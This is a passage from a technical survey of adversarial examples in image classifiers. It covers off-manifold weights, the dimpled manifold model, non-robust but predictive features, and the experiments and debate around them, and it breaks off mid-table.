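The entries of each $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm1/\sqrt m$ and stay fixed. All inputs lie in a subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the data.

Each step of gradient descent changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs. Every training input lies in $P$, so the sum does too. The part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. Its inner product with natural inputs is zero, so it does not affect the network's output on them or the training loss.

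These leftover weights matter as soon as an input leaves the subspace. At an input $x_0$ that activates $k$ hidden units, the orthogonal part of the network's gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over those units. Each term is an independent random vector with expected squared length $\ell/(md)$, so the sum has expected squared length $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

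$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. Suppose the 153 leading directions of MNIST held all of its variance, so that $\ell=631$, and half the units were active. The orthogonal gradient would then have a typical length of 0.63 and a guaranteed length of 0.45.

A large gradient does not guarantee a successful attack, because hidden units can switch on or off as the input moves. The proof therefore uses a perturbation that involves every unit, active or not. For an input that the network classifies as positive, it is

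$$z=\alpha\Big(\sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i-\sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i\Big).$$

Because the vectors $\hat w_i$ are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, adding $z$ raises the input to each unit with a negative output weight by about $\alpha\ell/d$ and lowers the input to each unit with a positive output weight by the same amount. No unit with a positive output weight can therefore switch on and cancel the attack. Only the length of $z$ depends on $x_0$, so the same direction works for every input with a positive prediction, and the opposite direction works for the rest.

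The length needed is at most

$$\|z\|_2\le 8\sqrt2\,N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}$$

for a positive prediction, where $k'$ counts the active units that push towards the other class. If $k'$ and $\ell$ are fixed fractions of $m$ and $d$, the perturbation is of the order of the network's output. For the training examples nearest the boundary, that output grows no faster than $\log^2 d$, because the logistic loss becomes almost flat and training effectively stops. Inputs with entries of ordinary size have length about $\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions the attack is much shorter than the input.

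The theorem predicts how the perturbation scales better than it predicts its size. In the MNIST example, with a quarter of the units counted in $k'$, the bound is about $50\,N(x_0)$, while dividing the output by the typical gradient gives $1.6\,N(x_0)$. The proof also requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most three hidden units at $d=784$. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their technique.

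### Smaller initial weights and $\ell_2$ regularisation

The vulnerability comes from leftover initial weights, so one remedy is to start with smaller ones. If the initial entries have standard deviation $\beta$, the orthogonal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with the same high probability. Reducing $\beta$ from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ brings this bound below $1/\sqrt d$. By the gradient estimate, an orthogonal attack on an output of ordinary size would then have to be about as long as the input. For MNIST, the initial weights would be about 40 times smaller than usual.

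The other remedy is $\ell_2$ regularisation, which adds $\tfrac12\lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|_2^2$ to the loss. Each training step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, and nothing in the data restores them. After $T$ steps they are $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times their original size. With $\eta\lambda=0.0001$, a 40-fold reduction takes about 37,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They attacked 200 images with projected gradient descent and measured the size of the perturbation needed to change each prediction. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights made orthogonal and unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Unlike ordinary MNIST images, the projected images fit the theory's assumptions exactly.

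### Projecting attacks on real images

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) had already proposed a more general account in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training example on the correct side. A short step perpendicular to the manifold is then enough to cross the boundary.

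To test this, they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Slightly changing each number in the code shows which directions in the image the autoencoder treats as natural. They then made $\ell_2$ attacks with projected gradient descent and projected each perturbation onto those directions.

Shamir and colleagues report the average ratio of the whole perturbation's length to the length of its on-manifold part. The table converts these averages into approximate lengths for a perturbation of length 1.

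| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length on the manifold | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Length off the manifold | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| On-manifold length of a random perturbation | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| On-manifold part's share of the effect on the output | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The on-manifold and off-manifold parts look very different once amplified for display. In an attack that turns an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkens the strokes that close the two loops. In one that turns a plane into a ship, it makes the ground blue like the sea. The off-manifold parts are hard to interpret. However, an autoencoder trained on digits mostly produces digit-like changes, so some of the resemblance to digits comes from the projection itself. The projection does not explain why the changes point towards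 the target class.

### Objections to the dimpled manifold model

The lengths alone are weak evidence that networks are more sensitive to off-manifold directions. A random perturbation also lies almost entirely off the manifold, because most directions do. Only the CIFAR-10 attacks were more perpendicular to the manifold than a random perturbation would be. On MNIST, the on-manifold part had about 3.6 times the squared length expected by chance, so the network was more sensitive to an average direction on the manifold than to one off it. The off-manifold part was still larger because there were 48 times as many off-manifold directions. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can separate its digits.

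The other measurements add little independent support. If a network is roughly linear near an image, the on-manifold part's share of the effect equals its share of the perturbation's squared length, which is about 7% for MNIST and 3% for the other two datasets, and the measured shares are close to this. The same holds for a further experiment that kept every step of the attack either on or off the manifold. Under a linear approximation, on-manifold attacks should be 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long as unrestricted ones on the three datasets, and the measured figures were 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. Off-manifold attacks were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

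*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) explains why such results should be expected. An attack confined to a subspace can succeed only if the subspace overlaps substantially with the classifier's gradients. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of a gradient's length. For 768 of MNIST's 784 dimensions, this is about 99%, so an attack confined to such a subspace would also need to be only about 1% longer than an unrestricted one.

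The autoencoder is another weak point. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average $\ell_2$ distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, but an average attack length of only about 0.3. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001. If that is an average over pixel values, it implies a distance of about 0.55, which is smaller than 7.88 but still longer than the average attack. Some directions that they count as off-manifold may therefore be natural detail that the autoencoder failed to capture.

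The later theorem of Melamed and colleagues supports the model's prediction of short orthogonal attacks but explains them differently. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop large perpendicular gradients during training because these make the data easier to fit. In the theorem, training leaves the perpendicular weights at their initial values. The difference depends partly on where the data lie. The theorem covers only subspaces through the origin, but in one toy experiment by Shamir and colleagues the data lie on a plane at height 0.5, so every training input has a perpendicular coordinate of 0.5 and training can change the weights in that direction.

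Neither account requires the orthogonal directions to help with classification, although such directions can still predict the class in real images. Training a classifier on the attacks offers a way to check whether they do. According to *Discussion and Author Responses* in Distill, a classifier trained on attacks that exploit a useless feature would not generalise to natural images.

### Low-variance features that separate the classes

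In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) point to earlier studies in which dimension reduction did not make networks robust, as it should have if redundant directions were the whole problem. They propose that the harm can also come from directions along which the data vary little but which carry information about the class.

Haldar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies less and separates the rest. They call wing length, the high-variance feature, "on-manifold" and the presence of a beak, the low-variance feature, "off-manifold". Their off-manifold direction therefore contains part of the signal, unlike the directions orthogonal to $P$ in the theorem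 of Melamed and colleagues.

Gradient descent learns the two features at different speeds. The loss curves sharply along high-variance features, which limits the step size in every direction. If the features have standard deviations $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$, the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows with $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$. A tenfold difference in standard deviation makes learning these weights about 100 times slower. Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network.

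When the classes overlap in the high-variance features, the loss first falls quickly to a threshold set by the overlap, then more slowly as the other weights converge. If the overlap is small, the loss is already close to zero at the threshold, and the classifier may get every training example right while its boundary still runs close to some of them. Longer training should then improve robustness. Shrinking the off-manifold weights, which helps when the data doesn't vary in those directions, could do harm here.

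Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction on convolutional networks without adversarial training. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the data), but accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack kept rising over 1,000 epochs. It rose faster with KFAC, a method that adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. At a budget of 0.3, networks trained with KFAC reached about 80% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs without KFAC gave about 60% at a budget of 8/255.

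A failing attack may partly explain these accuracies. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially trained network, which would be remarkable for ordinary training. They measured robustness with projected gradient descent, which follows a gradient that shrinks exponentially as the network's margin grows. At a margin of 110, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stops changing the input. Very long training can produce large margins, so an attack that targets the margin directly would be a better test.

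Networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales internal values, gained no robustness from longer training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the different kind of margin these networks tend to learn. So even by their account, slow learning of low-variance features can't be the only cause of vulnerability.

### Tangent and normal risk

Testing on-manifold and off-manifold attacks separately can miss attacks that combine them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, derive a bound that accounts for this. For a curved manifold, they define the normal risk $R_{\mathrm{nor}}$ as the share of inputs that an attacker can defeat by moving perpendicular to the manifold. The in-manifold, or tangential, risk $R_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the share that the attacker can defeat by moving to another point on it. For budgets that are small enough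 for the manifold's curvature,

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R_{\mathrm{std}}+R_{\mathrm{nor}}(\varepsilon)+R_{\mathrm{in}}(2\varepsilon)+R_{\mathrm{near}}(\varepsilon),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the ordinary error. The last term counts inputs that resist both restricted attacks but lie within $2\varepsilon$ of a point on the manifold with a successful normal attack.

An attack moves $x$ to $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. The proof then takes $x''$, the point on the manifold nearest to $x'$. This point is also at most $\varepsilon$ from $x'$, so it lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the classifier gets $x''$ wrong, $x$ is open to an in-manifold attack of size $2\varepsilon$. Otherwise, $x'$ is a successful normal attack on $x''$.

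The extra term can account for almost all of the risk. Suppose every point on the line from 0 to 1 belongs to one class, and the decision boundary runs at height 1 above it, except at 100 narrow, evenly spaced dips that bring the boundary down to 0.05 and together cover 1% of the line. With a budget of 0.1, the normal risk is 1% and the in-manifold risk is zero. But the full adversarial risk is 100%, because any input can reach a dip by moving at most 0.005 sideways and just over 0.05 upwards.

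If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears too. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to train only against normal attacks, but the example shows that a normal risk close to zero guarantees little.

The experiments use only toy data and hardly test normal attacks. In one, the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and a vertical line through its centre divides the classes. At a budget of 0.1, the ordinary classifier's adversarial risk was 7.1%, within the bound of 16.5%. But about 6.4% of the circle lies within 0.1 of the dividing line, where an attack can move an input into the other class. Most of the measured risk therefore came from perturbations that are not consistent, and even a perfect classifier would have had that part of the risk.

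### Robust overfitting with consistent perturbations

In the linear models of Donhauser and colleagues, the inputs are isotropic Gaussian vectors that fill the whole space, so an attack orthogonal to the signal never leaves the data manifold. The true label depends only on $\langle\theta^\star,x\rangle$, where $\theta^\star$ is a fixed vector of length 1. At test time, the attacker may use any perturbation in

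$$\mathcal U_p(\varepsilon)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ \langle\theta^\star,\delta\rangle=0\}.$$

Fitting the training labels exactly (interpolation) makes the model less robust to these consistent attacks than it could be, even when every label is correct.

For regression, Donhauser and colleagues use $p=2$ and train without attacks. Training against consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of $\theta^\star$, while training against ordinary $\ell_2$ perturbations would prevent an exact fit. If $\theta$ is the learned vector and $\theta_\perp$ its part orthogonal to $\theta^\star$, the worst attack adds $\varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_2$ to the size of each prediction error. The average squared error under attack is then

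$$\|\theta-\theta^\star\|_2^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\|\theta_\perp\|_2\,\|\theta-\theta^\star\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|\theta_\perp\|_2^2 .$$

An exact fit is best without an attacker, but under attack the orthogonal part adds more to the error, so a ridge penalty, which reduces that part, becomes worthwhile. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for noiseless data with four times as many dimensions as examples and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the budget used in the paper's plots.

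| Model | Ordinary risk | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Best ridge penalty under attack | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always predicts zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact fit does worse under attack than a model that has learned nothing, and the best ridge model does only slightly better than such a model. The ridge model recovers an eighth of $\theta^\star$, compared with a quarter for the exact fit. In this example, the penalty improves robustness largely by shrinking the model's weights.

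For classification, Donhauser and colleagues switch to $\ell_\infty$ budgets and adversarial training, with $\theta^\star$ along the first coordinate. They train one set of models against all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$ and another against only the consistent ones. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, unrestricted training attacks can push about 8% of the examples across the true boundary, in effect giving them wrong labels. The two kinds of training gave similar robust errors, and in both cases a ridge penalty beat an exact fit, which suggests that these wrong labels do not explain robust overfitting.

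Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the spread of weight across coordinates. A consistent $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|\theta_\perp\|_1$, which is large when many coordinates have small weights. Without a penalty, training maximises the smallest margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising every margin spreads weight over many coordinates. With a strong penalty, training favours a large average margin, which it can achieve with fewer coordinates. Their simulations fit this explanation. Flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible also reduced the robust error, although a well-chosen ridge penalty worked better.

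A similar effect appeared in small neural networks that separate the digits 1 and 3, after images that were hard to fit were removed. Stopping training early gave higher robust accuracy than training to the end. These tests used ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so they don't show how much of the damage came from orthogonal directions.

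## Predictive features that humans do not use

Splitting a perturbation into signal and noise is straightforward only if human judgment and statistical estimates match on which directions predict the class. They differ on patterns that look like noise to people but still predict the class on new images.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model of this conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ (0.95 in the paper's example) and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is weak, with a normal distribution of mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

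Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.03$. Each one alone predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. But their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time, and it predicts the label better than the strong feature does.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, giving it exactly the distribution of the other class. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The table compares three classifiers, the last of which weights all the features optimally for unattacked data.

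| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of weak features | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| Best combination | 99.95% | 66% | 0.5% |

No cleverer classifier can avoid this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error is at most $e$, its accuracy under an attack with $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$ is at most

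$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

Suppose an input of class $+1$ has a correct strong feature, and an attacker reverses its weak features. The result looks just like a natural input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong. With $p=0.95$, the attacked input is 19 times as common as the natural input it resembles, so avoiding one error on natural data can cause up to 19 errors under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

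Whether this attack is consistent depends on the oracle. Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label, as an observer who looks only at the strong feature usually would. The best statistical classifier would assign most of the attacked inputs to the other class, which would be correct under the natural data distribution. Estimating the signal from class means would not support the human label either, because 92% of the squared length of the class mean lies in the weak features.

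The vulnerability remains with unlimited data, so overfitting does not cause it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$, a standard linear support vector machine has over 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one. For any budget below 1, adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and has accuracy $p$ with or without an attack.

A similar pattern appeared on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

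### Training on robust features alone

In the strong-and-weak model, one can read off which features are which. For images, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from a general definition. A feature is any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. Its usefulness and its robust usefulness are

$$\mathbb E[y f(x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big],$$

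where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful non-robust feature has clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. In the example above, the strong feature scores 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 at a budget of 0.06. The average of the weak features, after scaling, goes from 0.95 to −0.95.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they built a new image that produced nearly the same values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They started each new image from another randomly chosen training image, so patterns that the robust network ignores would mostly come from that starting image, whose class is unrelated to the new image's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. Finally, they trained new networks on each set, without any attacks during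 training, and tested them on the original test images.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Accuracy at $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

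Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.25 from under 5% to 48%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered this accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The networks trained on the new data were still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the difference between the constructed images and natural ones. In a closely related version of the experiment that started from random noise, robust accuracy was 62% on constructed test images but 48% on natural ones.

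### Training on perturbed images with the target labels

The more surprising experiment used only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeled it as that class. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person.

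In one version, the target class was random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every image of class 3 was labeled class 4. A network that learned what people see in those images would be systematically wrong on the original test set.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
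| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These are accuracies on unperturbed test images with their correct labels. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify natural images. Under the next-class scheme, the networks' predictions matched the correct labels far more often (43.7%) than the shifted ones (16.2%), although a network that relied on the visible content of the training images would have predicted the shifted ones.

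The result depended on which network supplied the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network instead, training on the next-class set gave 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. A small perturbation could not reverse the features the robust network relied on, so the new network learned from the visible content.

Predictive features that humans do not use could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to perturb images toward the next class, labelled them as that class, and trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks made against the ResNet-50 also fooled networks of that architecture trained on ordinary data.

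### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

Ilyas and colleagues also give a theoretical account, for two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The metric induced by the data measures a change relative to the noise in its direction, while the $\ell_2$ norm that limits the attacker treats all directions equally. An attacker can therefore use a small perturbation in a direction with little noise to have a large effect on the classifier.

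Their theorem expresses the vulnerability through this mismatch. Suppose the attacker pays a penalty proportional to $C$ times the squared length of the perturbation. (The theorem is printed with the plain length, but the derivation needs the square.) If the noise has variances $s_1,\dots,s_d$ and the classifier knows the true means and variances, the extra loss under attack is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\left(1+\frac{1}{C s_i-1}\right)^2-d .$$

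For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when the variances are equal. With $C=2$, variances of 1 and 4 give 3.31, while two variances of 2.5 give 1.13.

Adversarial training makes the learned geometry more like the attacker's. For small enough budgets, the learned means stay correct but each variance $s$ becomes

$$s_{\mathrm r}=\frac s2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac s\lambda+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. If $\lambda$ were 1, the variances of 1 and 4 would become 2.6 and 5.8. The classifier would then act as if the quiet direction were noisier than it is and rely on it less. For the earlier signal $\mu=(2,\,2)$, the share of the worst attack outside the signal direction would fall from 26% to 13%. In the least favourable case, where $\mu$ may point in any direction, the angle between the weights and $\mu$ would fall from 37 to 22 degrees.

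The non-robust feature in this model is a real difference between the classes, so it predicts the class on new data. Adversarial training gives it less weight because it is poorly aligned with the attacker's norm.

### Objections and replies

Distill published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their replies. In one response, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. A small push towards the target class can make a robust feature slightly more common among images with that label, even if it cannot reverse the feature in any one image. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust linear features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% when the targets were random, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, when the target was the next class.

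Robust features therefore explain some of the result with random targets, and a stronger classifier might find more of them. The total to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3%, the CIFAR-10 figure in Ilyas and colleagues' paper. Goh uses 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet, so the leak is proportionally larger than in Goh's comparison. The next-class experiment is much better evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed it partly to rule out this explanation.

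*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from mislabelled images even without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, labelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on clothing images with labels from a digit classifier recognised 91% of MNIST digits. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that made them, much as a teacher's predictions do in distillation.

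Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network could learn to classify natural images only if the features it copied were useful. They also pointed to an experiment in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), where the labels again matched a trained network's predictions but the new network did not learn the correct classes. Imitation alone can't explain the difference between that result and theirs.

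Nakkiran's experiment is also the most important objection. He searched for perturbations that make one network misclassify an input while ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, still classify it correctly. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

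| Perturbations in the training set | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard $\ell_\infty$ attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack that spares other networks | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The second attack left nothing from which a new network could learn the correct classes. It evidently exploited directions that affect one network's output but hardly predict the class. Nakkiran also built a dataset with no plausible non-robust features, consisting of nearly all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.9 on these images. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted the wrong labels failed on almost every test image under changes of 0.01, but the same network was robust if training stopped after one epoch. Hao and Zhang analysed this kind of damage, caused by fitting label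 noise, in regression.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that removing these flaws would not stop every attack, because others exploit predictive features. The two sets of experiments are compatible, but neither shows how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from each source.

The definition of a non-robust feature can also fail to separate signal from noise. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one such feature by adding a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum predicts the class and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, although the part under attack contains no class information. Ilyas and colleagues concede the point but argue that it cannot explain their next-class results, because an attack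 on such a sum would reverse only the useless part, and a new network trained on the attacked images would associate the robust part with the wrong label.

### Why standard training learns the weak features

The linear model shows why relying on weak features improves accuracy, but a network could fit its training data with either weak or strong features. Li and Li (2024) study which kind gradient descent learns. In their model, each class has a robust feature vector $u$ and a non-robust one $v$, and all these vectors are orthogonal. A few patches of an image contain $\alpha u$ plus noise, and many contain $\beta v$ plus noise. $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$, which is comparable to the length of the noise in a patch.

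The network applies the same filters to every patch, cubes the responses when they are small, and adds up the results. Early in training, the weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of that weight times the sum of the feature's cubed strengths across patches. Suppose one patch has a robust feature $u$ of strength 3 and 100 patches have a non-robust feature $v$ of strength 1. The sums are 27 and 100, so from equal starting weights, the weight on $v$ grows almost four times as fast. The gap then widens because a larger weight grows faster. Once the network classifies the training images correctly from $v$, minimizing the loss does little to increase the weight on $u$.

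An attacker with a per-coordinate budget of 1 can then replace the class's non-robust feature with another class's in all 100 patches. The same budget reduces the robust feature only from 3 to 2.

Adversarial training changes which feature grows faster. The training attack follows the network's gradient, so it targets $v$ as soon as the network relies on $v$. If the attack removes 0.9 from every feature, the sums become $2.1^3\approx9.3$ for the robust feature and $100\times0.1^3=0.1$ for the non-robust one. Li and Li prove that adversarial training strengthens robust feature learning and suppresses non-robust feature learning, and they report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

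A robust feature doesn't guarantee a robust network, because an attacker could paste weak copies of another class's robust feature into the other patches, as with Lee and Chung's student network.

### Measurements on trained networks

If attacks exploit both shared features and flaws of individual networks, it should be possible to separate the two. He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, tried this on CIFAR-10 shortly before the debate in Distill. They attacked one network to get a perturbation $\delta$, and then attacked the average of nine other networks with the same architecture but different starting weights to get a shared perturbation $\delta_{\mathrm{sh}}$. What remains of $\delta$ after removing its projection onto the shared one is specific to the first network's random start:

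$$\delta_{\mathrm{init}}=\delta-\frac{\langle\delta,\delta_{\mathrm{sh}}\rangle}{\|\delta_{\mathrm{sh}}\|_2^2}\,\delta_{\mathrm{sh}} .$$

He et al. call $\delta_{\mathrm{init}}$ the noise component. "Noise" here refers to randomness in the network's starting weights, not in the image. The table shows how often each perturbation changed a prediction.

| Perturbation | ResNet-18, attacked network | ResNet-18, new copies | DenseNet-121, attacked network | DenseNet-121, new copies |
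|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attack | 68.3% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 49.8% |
| Shared | 63.7% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Specific to the random start | 60.2% | 20.3% | 64.9% | 29.6% |

For ResNet-18, only about 8% of the full attack's squared length lay along the shared perturbation, though this is about 240 times the share expected from a random direction. The rest of the attack worked well on the attacked network but poorly on others, as expected if it exploited leftover initial weights like those in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

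Next, He and colleagues divided the shared perturbation into a part that works across architectures, which they attribute to the data, and a part specific to one architecture. They tested both parts on new copies of four architectures. The architecture-specific part changed 37% to 45% of predictions on its own architecture and 26% to 30% on the others. The corresponding figures for the part attributed to the data were 55% to 60% and 56% to 64%.

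The separation is only approximate. The networks had just ten epochs of training, and the experiment didn't include random perturbations of the same size for comparison. Subtracting 1.2 times the projection also isolated the initialisation-specific part better than exact orthogonality did, with a gap of 41 points between the attacked network and the others, compared with 36 for subtracting it once. Transfer shows only that networks share a weakness. Testing whether the shared part predicts the class requires training on it, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

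Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked instead for directions that a network associates with a particular class. For each class, they moved images of other classes to the decision boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. They averaged over many images to get a set of shared directions, ordered by curvature. Moving along the most positively curved directions pushed images of all kinds into the class, and the most negatively curved ones pushed them out. Directions in which the boundary was nearly flat had little effect.

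One direction for the "frog" class looks like a mild diamond pattern, and adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network classify the picture as a frog. People see no connection between the pattern and frogs. Yet Jetley and colleagues report that networks also use such directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them to gain robustness also reduces accuracy.

These directions also differ from the signal vector $\mu$ in the simple models, where adding $\mu$ favours one class and subtracting it favours the other. Along many of the directions that Jetley and colleagues found, the class score rises whether one adds or subtracts the pattern. The network responds to the pattern's magnitude, regardless of its sign, so a single inner product with a class-mean direction would miss part of what the network uses.

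Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, study attacks that reconstruct the faces of people in a recognition network's training data. They reversed the usual gradient steps of adversarial training so that the network would rely less on robust features and more on non-robust ones. For one ResNet-152, the share of reconstructions that a separate network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. They report higher accuracy than competing defences, but greater vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.

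This fits the idea that a network can recognise people accurately from patterns that do not produce a recognisable face. Low robust accuracy is an imperfect measure of those patterns because useless weights, such as those Nakkiran exploited, would also lower it. A separate network also evaluated the reconstructions, and its results may differ from a person's judgement.

### Three parts instead of two

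These results call for a split into three parts:

$$\delta=\delta_{\mathrm H}+\delta_{\mathrm M}+\delta_0 .$$

Here $\delta_{\mathrm H}$ changes signal that people use, $\delta_{\mathrm M}$ changes signal that only models use, and $\delta_0$ lies in directions with no class information. If the three sets of directions are orthogonal, the squared lengths of the components add up to the squared length of the whole perturbation, as before. In the two-way split, $\delta_{\mathrm M}$ counts as signal if we estimate the signal from data, and as noise if we rely on human judgement.

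| Part | In the strong-and-weak model | Evidence that it changes | Test on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_{\mathrm H}$ | The strong feature | For people and models | People's judgements of the changed image |
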